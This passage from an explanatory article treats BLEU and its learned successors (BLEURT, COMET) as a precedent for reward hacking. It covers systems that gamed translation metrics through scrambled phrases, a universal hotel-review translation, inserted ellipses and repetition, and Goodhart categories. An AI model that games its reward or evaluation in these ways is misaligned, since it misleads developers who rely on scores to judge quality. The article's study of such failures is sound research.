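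Both systems were built to maximize BLEU, so the experiment does not show that BLEU is a bad target with every set of references. The systems also differed in the original language of their development text. The first system's text included material originally written in German, while the second's was all originally English, like the sentences that the linguists rated. Freitag and colleagues did not have people rate the first system at earlier stages, so its quality may have risen along with BLEU, but by less than it could have.

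In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu and colleagues compared an English-to-French system trained in the standard way with the same system after they refined it with reinforcement learning. During refinement, the system generated translations of the training sentences, and the training procedure adjusted its parameters to make those with high rewards more probable. The reward was GLEU, a relative of BLEU that works better on single sentences. GLEU is the share of the output's n-grams that match the reference or the share of the reference's n-grams that match the output, whichever is smaller. The researchers combined this reward with the original training objective to keep training stable, and stopped when BLEU on a development set was no longer improving.

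They then asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6:

| Translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59. Reinforcement learning added another 0.81 BLEU points, which at the same rate would have raised the rating by about 0.14. The rating fell by 0.02, too little to count as evidence of harm. Wu and colleagues suggested that the sample might have been too small, the gain in BLEU too slight for people to notice, or BLEU a poor match for what human raters perceive as quality. They left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production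 data because they doubted "whether RL improves the real translation quality or simply the BLEU metric".

This experiment tests over-optimization better than the comparisons between metrics do, because it pushed the same system further toward a BLEU-like score. Its result resembles the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which raising the metric further no longer helps. However, the result comes from one language pair. For English to German, the second stage did not raise BLEU on the test text.

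### Searching for BLEU alone

Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2016), in *Climbing Mount BLEU*, removed almost every restriction on optimizing for BLEU. They started with English translations of German news articles from a phrase-based system already tuned with MERT. A program then proposed random changes, such as choosing a different translation for a phrase or swapping two phrases, and kept a change only if it raised the document's BLEU score. After about 33 million proposed changes, the mean score over 52 documents had risen from 19.3 to 50.4.

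The researchers compared the old and new translations of 100 sentences, in random order and without labels. They judged the new version worse in 59 cases, better in 23 and equal in 18. They added that the sentences that got worse often got much worse, while the improvements were generally small. Since they did the judging themselves and probably could often recognize the scrambled versions, the exact numbers deserve some caution, but their examples leave little doubt about the direction. One sentence went as follows:

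- **Reference:** "in this sense, the measures will partially undermine the american democratic system."
- **Before the search:** "in this sense, undermine these measures in the democratic system of the united states."
- **After the search:** "the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american."

The first translation is ungrammatical, but a reader can work out the meaning. The second matches longer phrases from the reference but puts them in an order that makes no sense. This is a real example of the scrambling that the 2006 paper had constructed by hand.

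Smith and colleagues also started the search from random translations, which made little difference. The mean score rose from 3.6 to 50.2, and the results were similarly poor. To test whether the search was getting stuck, they replaced the human references with random translations that the system could produce exactly. The search then reached a mean score of 98.4, so the ceiling near 50 came mostly from the system's stock of phrases, which lacked what it needed to reproduce the human translations.

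A perfect BLEU score would be harmless, because with a single reference and normal sentence lengths, the surest way to reach 100 is to reproduce the human translation. The damage arose because the search could not reach that score and instead collected fragments that matched the reference and combined them however it could.

No working translation system could do the same thing, because the search used the reference translations of the text it was translating. The search also gave no weight to the language model or the system's other features, which would have penalized most of the nonsense. The combined score from those features fell as BLEU rose. The experiment shows the extreme case of what happens when a search optimizes only BLEU.

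Smith and colleagues argued that BLEU can work well for comparing translations produced without using it, as in the 2002 tests, even though searching for translations with high BLEU scores does not reliably find good ones.

This search did much more damage than Google's reinforcement learning, even though Google's method could change the many parameters of a large neural network. Google started from a good system, kept the original training objective as part of the new one, and raised BLEU by less than a point, whereas the search optimized only BLEU and raised it by 31 points. Smith and colleagues thought that ordinary tuning was unlikely to produce such bad translations, because developers choose features that favor good ones. They suggested that a search combining BLEU with those features might still be useful for tuning.

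## How the case is used as a precedent for reward hacking

Developers now train language models partly to produce answers that a reward model rates highly. A reward model is usually a neural network that has learned from human preferences to rate answers. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job, since both take generated text and return a score meant to match human judgment. If so, the experience with BLEU should be relevant to reward hacking. Later papers cite different parts of that experience, and not always accurately.

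### What later work cites

In Gehrmann's account, overlap metrics such as BLEU were early reward models for text. From about 2016, researchers used reinforcement learning to train translation, captioning and summarization systems on these metrics, and some systems learned to write disfluent text that scored well. Gehrmann calls this reward hacking. He cites Reiter's survey on the metrics' general drawbacks and a 2020 study by Choshen and colleagues on their drawbacks in reinforcement learning, but not the 2006 paper.

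The experiments support a weaker claim about translation. Google's reinforcement learning barely changed human ratings, and the garbled output came from Smith and colleagues' unrestricted search.

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, studied rewards learned from human annotations. They use "reward gaming" to describe training that achieves high rewards but produces low-quality text. They avoid "reward hacking" because it also covers tampering, in which a system changes the reward itself. They don't cite the 2006 paper either, and they use BLEU mainly as a separate check on systems trained for other rewards. They cite Google's 2016 experiment, but for its remedy of combining the reward with the original training objective.

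Two papers on translation cite the 2006 paper directly. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) cites it for BLEU's general weakness, including its tolerance of scrambled word order. It cites Google's experiment and Choshen and colleagues for the effects of optimizing BLEU. These citations match what each source found.

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) says the 2006 paper by Callison-Burch and colleagues shows how optimizing a system directly for BLEU "need not lead to improvements in translation quality according to humans". But Callison-Burch and colleagues ran no such experiment, and Google's result would have been a better citation.

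Such slips may be more likely because researchers in the two fields rarely read each other's work. Gehrmann analyzed up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10 percent of citations crossed between fields. The count is approximate because it relied on keywords in titles and abstracts. Gehrmann also ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022, on the difficult part of a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the better of two translations. From English to Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the much larger GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, it was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for GPT-4o.

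### Optimizing the metrics that replaced BLEU

Learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT, which predict human ratings, can give credit for correct synonyms and generally correlate better with human judgments than BLEU does. Researchers soon tried them as training targets.

Shu and colleagues started with ordinary neural systems translating into English and trained them further to raise BLEURT:

| Source language | BLEU, before | BLEU, after | BLEURT, before | BLEURT, after |
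|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.2 | 28.9 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.1 | 34.2 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.2 | 33.1 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.8 | 20.8 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

They also trained versions on a smoothed form of BLEU, which raised BLEU by less than one point in every language. Crowd workers then compared translations of 50 sentences each from German, Russian and Japanese, with three workers per comparison. Besides adequacy and fluency, they judged coverage, meaning how much of the source's information the translation kept. The combined results against the original systems, leaving out ties, were:

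| Criterion | BLEURT-trained better | Original better | BLEU-trained better | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 24% | 22% | 26% | 16% |
| Fluency | 21% | 21% | 21% | 17% |
| Coverage | 23% | 17% | 22% | 16% |

Shu and colleagues concluded that training on BLEURT tends to improve adequacy and coverage. But the gains are small, and the BLEU-trained systems beat the originals by at least as much on every criterion. With at most 150 sentences per figure, none of these combined differences is statistically significant. The clearest result concerns BLEU as a measure, since the Japanese score fell by eight points even though workers preferred the new system's adequacy nearly as often as the old one's (26 percent of cases versus 29 percent).

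Two years later, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a much worse outcome in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They trained translation systems on each of six metrics. When they optimized an English-to-German system for BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15 percent, but its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became negative. The system had learned to translate many different sentences as the same German hotel review. It produced one version for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and an almost identical one for another 386.

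The review begins by praising the hotel's location and contains "hilfehilfsbereit", which is not a German word. It scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations because they score well against any reference. They traced this one partly to the translation system's training data, which contained many hotel reviews. It was clear without human ratings that the translations had become useless, so this is over-optimization in its strongest form.

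The failure depended on the language and the metric. For translation into English, other metrics moved broadly in line with BLEURT. Optimizing the English-to-German system for COMET raised COMET by 13 percent and lowered BLEU by 15 percent, but did not cause a collapse.

Yan and colleagues had already used BLEU to choose the starting system, so optimizing that system for BLEU changed nothing. BLEU also has no universal translations, meaning fixed texts that score well against any reference, because no single text can share long word sequences with every reference. Exploits like the one Smith and colleagues found must be fitted to particular references, whereas the hotel review scored well under BLEURT even on sentences the system had never seen. Replacing BLEU made it easier to recognize good translations but introduced a new kind of error that optimization could exploit. Gehrmann credits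 metrics based on meaning with greatly reducing reward hacking, but the BLEURT result is an important exception.

Pang and colleagues used Sudoku to isolate how an accurate reward can fail in this way. They trained a classifier to recognize valid grids from a million examples. The only examples ending in 7 were 500 invalid grids labelled as valid. The classifier was right on 99.3 percent of held-out examples. They then trained a generator to complete grids, with the classifier's score as its reward. The average reward rose above 0.8, and around 85 percent of the grids ended in 7, but fewer than 15 percent were valid. A generator that learned from the examples labelled as valid, without a reward, produced valid grids 74.7 percent of the time.

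The same thing happened in translation. Pang and colleagues trained a reward on experts' annotations of errors in Chinese-to-English translations. The experts had marked 98.3 percent of ellipses ("...") as free of error, and after the system was trained on this reward, more than three quarters of its translations contained one. In another experiment, with BLEURT as the reward, translations of long German sentences became more repetitive as their scores rose. Highly repetitive text made up only 0.02 percent of the human-rated translations used to train BLEURT, which left few examples for training it to penalize repetition.

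Newer metrics are more robust but still miss some serious errors. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested eight metrics by corrupting the reference translations in seven ways. The learned metrics scored references in unrelated languages as nearly correct, and no metric detected wrong names. Among nine translation systems, corrupting names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs. These tests involved no optimization, so they show only that the metrics are imprecise, but they suggest which weaknesses an optimizer might exploit.

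### Building and judging a system with the same metric

Pombal and colleagues use "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a related one, helps both to build a system and to evaluate it. One common way to build with a metric is minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system generates a pool of candidate translations, 20 in their experiment, and the metric picks the one most similar on average to the others. The alternative, greedy decoding, takes the most probable next word at each step. For English to Chinese, the results were:

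| How the system chose its output | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.5 | 72.9 | 87.2 |
| Selection with BLEURT | 39.1 | 74.3 | 87.1 |
| Selection with COMET | 40.2 | 72.6 | 88.4 |

Each learned metric gave its highest score to the output it had helped to select. The scores therefore exaggerated the improvement and made its size hard to judge, but the improvement was real. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred translations chosen this way to those produced by greedy decoding.

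Switching to another metric for the final evaluation helps less than one might expect, because learned metrics share training data and therefore errors. In the 2024 contest at WMT, the annual machine translation conference, the system Tower-V2 used COMET, a learned metric, to select its output. It came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not in the human one. Pombal and colleagues then measured how closely metrics agreed with human judgments of Tower-V2 and its rivals, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. COMET scored 0.828, while two metrics not used to select the output scored 0.820 and 0.822.

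The proposed remedy is to predict the score COMET would have given without interference. The method learns the usual relationship between COMET and other metrics from systems that did not use COMET, then applies it to the one that did. The main version also scored 0.828, so it barely helped, though the best of several variants reached 0.866.

The organizers of the 2025 WMT contest planned to rank systems with a panel of language models acting as judges "to minimize the metric bias" (WMT, 2025). Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) still warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic ranking might favor systems that use metrics to choose their output. This ranking combined language-model judges with learned metrics for most languages, and some teams had used one of the judging methods as a reward in training.

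The human results appeared in November 2025. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. People rated its translations lower, by varying amounts. The places below count the human translation as an entry, and ranges show statistical ties:

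| Translation from English into | Automatic place | Human place | Human score (0 to 100) | Best machine's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1st | 2nd–4th | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Czech | 1st | 2nd | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 1st | 5th | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1st | 8th–12th | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1st | 11th–16th | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it by reinforcement learning on two scores closely related to those in the automatic ranking. The organizers wrote only that this "may" explain the gap. The Arabic result probably has another cause, since many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that some metrics are likely to miss in any system. As with the 2005 NIST evaluation, there was no version trained without the metrics for comparison. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the strongest of the smaller, openly released systems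 in ten language pairs, so training on metrics may well have improved it.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. In 2025, it had also used automatic scores to choose which systems people would evaluate. Entrants have kept looking for better scores to optimize. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes choosing among candidate translations by a series of head-to-head votes, and reports that this method correlates much better with human judgments than standard metric-based selection does.

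### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal. These categories help separate the different kinds of failure in BLEU and its successors, although some of the evidence fits them poorly.

In the simplest model of a **regressional** effect, where high scores partly reflect luck, the metric M is the goal G plus random noise. If both are normally distributed and the noise averages zero, the expected quality of an option with score m is

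$$E[G \mid M = m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_N^2}\,(m - \mu)$$

where μ is the average quality, and σ_G² and σ_N² are the variances of quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, a system that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. Choosing translations with COMET fits this description, since the chosen translations are better than greedy ones but by less than COMET indicates.

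The formula also shows why metrics become less useful as systems improve. When all systems are good, σ_G² is small and most of the difference in scores is noise. *North Small Translate* (2026), on a translation model from Cohere, describes this for the 2024 WMT test set, where errors in widely used languages have become so rare that differences in the learned metric xCOMET depend more on which words it scores higher. The formula treats a metric's errors as random, but a real translation metric that scores certain words higher does so every time.

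The hotel review and the scrambled sentences from Smith and colleagues' search are clear examples of an **extremal** effect, in which the old correlation fails on unusual cases. But the word "extremal" is slightly misleading for BLEU. The scrambled documents were unusual in how they reached their scores, which averaged only about 50 out of 100, while an exact copy of a reference gets the highest score.

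In a **causal** effect, someone intervenes in a way that changes the metric without a corresponding change in the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' grades without improving their learning. Chiang and colleagues' mixed system comes close to this, because it gained BLEU points by moving words from weblogs to newswire. But Manheim and Garrabrant separate selecting among existing options from intervening to change them, and tuning does both, because it selects weights that change the system's output. The same exploit can therefore count as extremal or causal.

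The fourth kind, **adversarial**, requires another agent with goals of its own. A phrase-based system with two dozen weights has no goals, so the category does not apply to it, but it may apply to people. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A field that rewards papers for higher BLEU scores, or a contest that ranks entries by known metrics, creates a similar incentive. There is no evidence that Shy-hunyuan-MT was meant to mislead anyone, and training on a good metric is a normal way to build a good system.

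### How far the comparison holds

BLEU most resembles later cases of reward hacking in how people came to trust the proxy. The IBM group validated BLEU in 2002 on translations that nobody had optimized for it, and developers then used it to choose among outputs that the validation had not covered. Pang and colleagues' Sudoku classifier failed for the same reason. It was 99.3 percent accurate on ordinary examples, but training led the generator to examples it misclassified. A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark likewise may not hold for outputs optimized against it.

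The remedies are also similar. Google kept the original training objective alongside its BLEU-like reward, and developers of language models commonly penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting point. These measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Pang and colleagues used such a penalty in their translation experiments, but the ellipses and repetition still appeared.

The tuned translation systems had no model of their metric. MERT tried out weights and kept those that scored best, and nothing in the resulting system represented BLEU or the fact that anyone was scoring it. The same is true of many standard examples of reward hacking. Pang and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle partway through the course, hitting targets that earned points. Trial and error is enough to produce this behavior. BLEU is a reasonable precedent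 for such cases, but it offers no evidence about a system that works out how its developers grade it and plans accordingly. It also doesn't cover tampering, because the translation systems could not alter the scoring program or the references.

Human judges also had an easier task in the BLEU experiments. Anyone who reads German can see that a hotel review is not a translation of a news report. Missing content was harder to notice because a text can read well without it, but comparing the text with a reference would reveal the gap. Reward models, by contrast, often score long answers whose content few people can check. Gehrmann cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning may produce errors that are increasingly hard for people to detect.

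Translation is losing the advantage of having reliable human ratings to check metrics against. According to Kim and colleagues, the human reference did not rank first in any of the 2024 WMT evaluations that relied on detailed error annotation, and annotators found errors in 19 to 87 percent of its segments. A researcher who rechecked the English-to-Serbian annotations from the 2025 contest found that annotators had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. When annotators miss errors like these, a gap between metric scores and human ratings is no longer enough to show that the metric is wrong.
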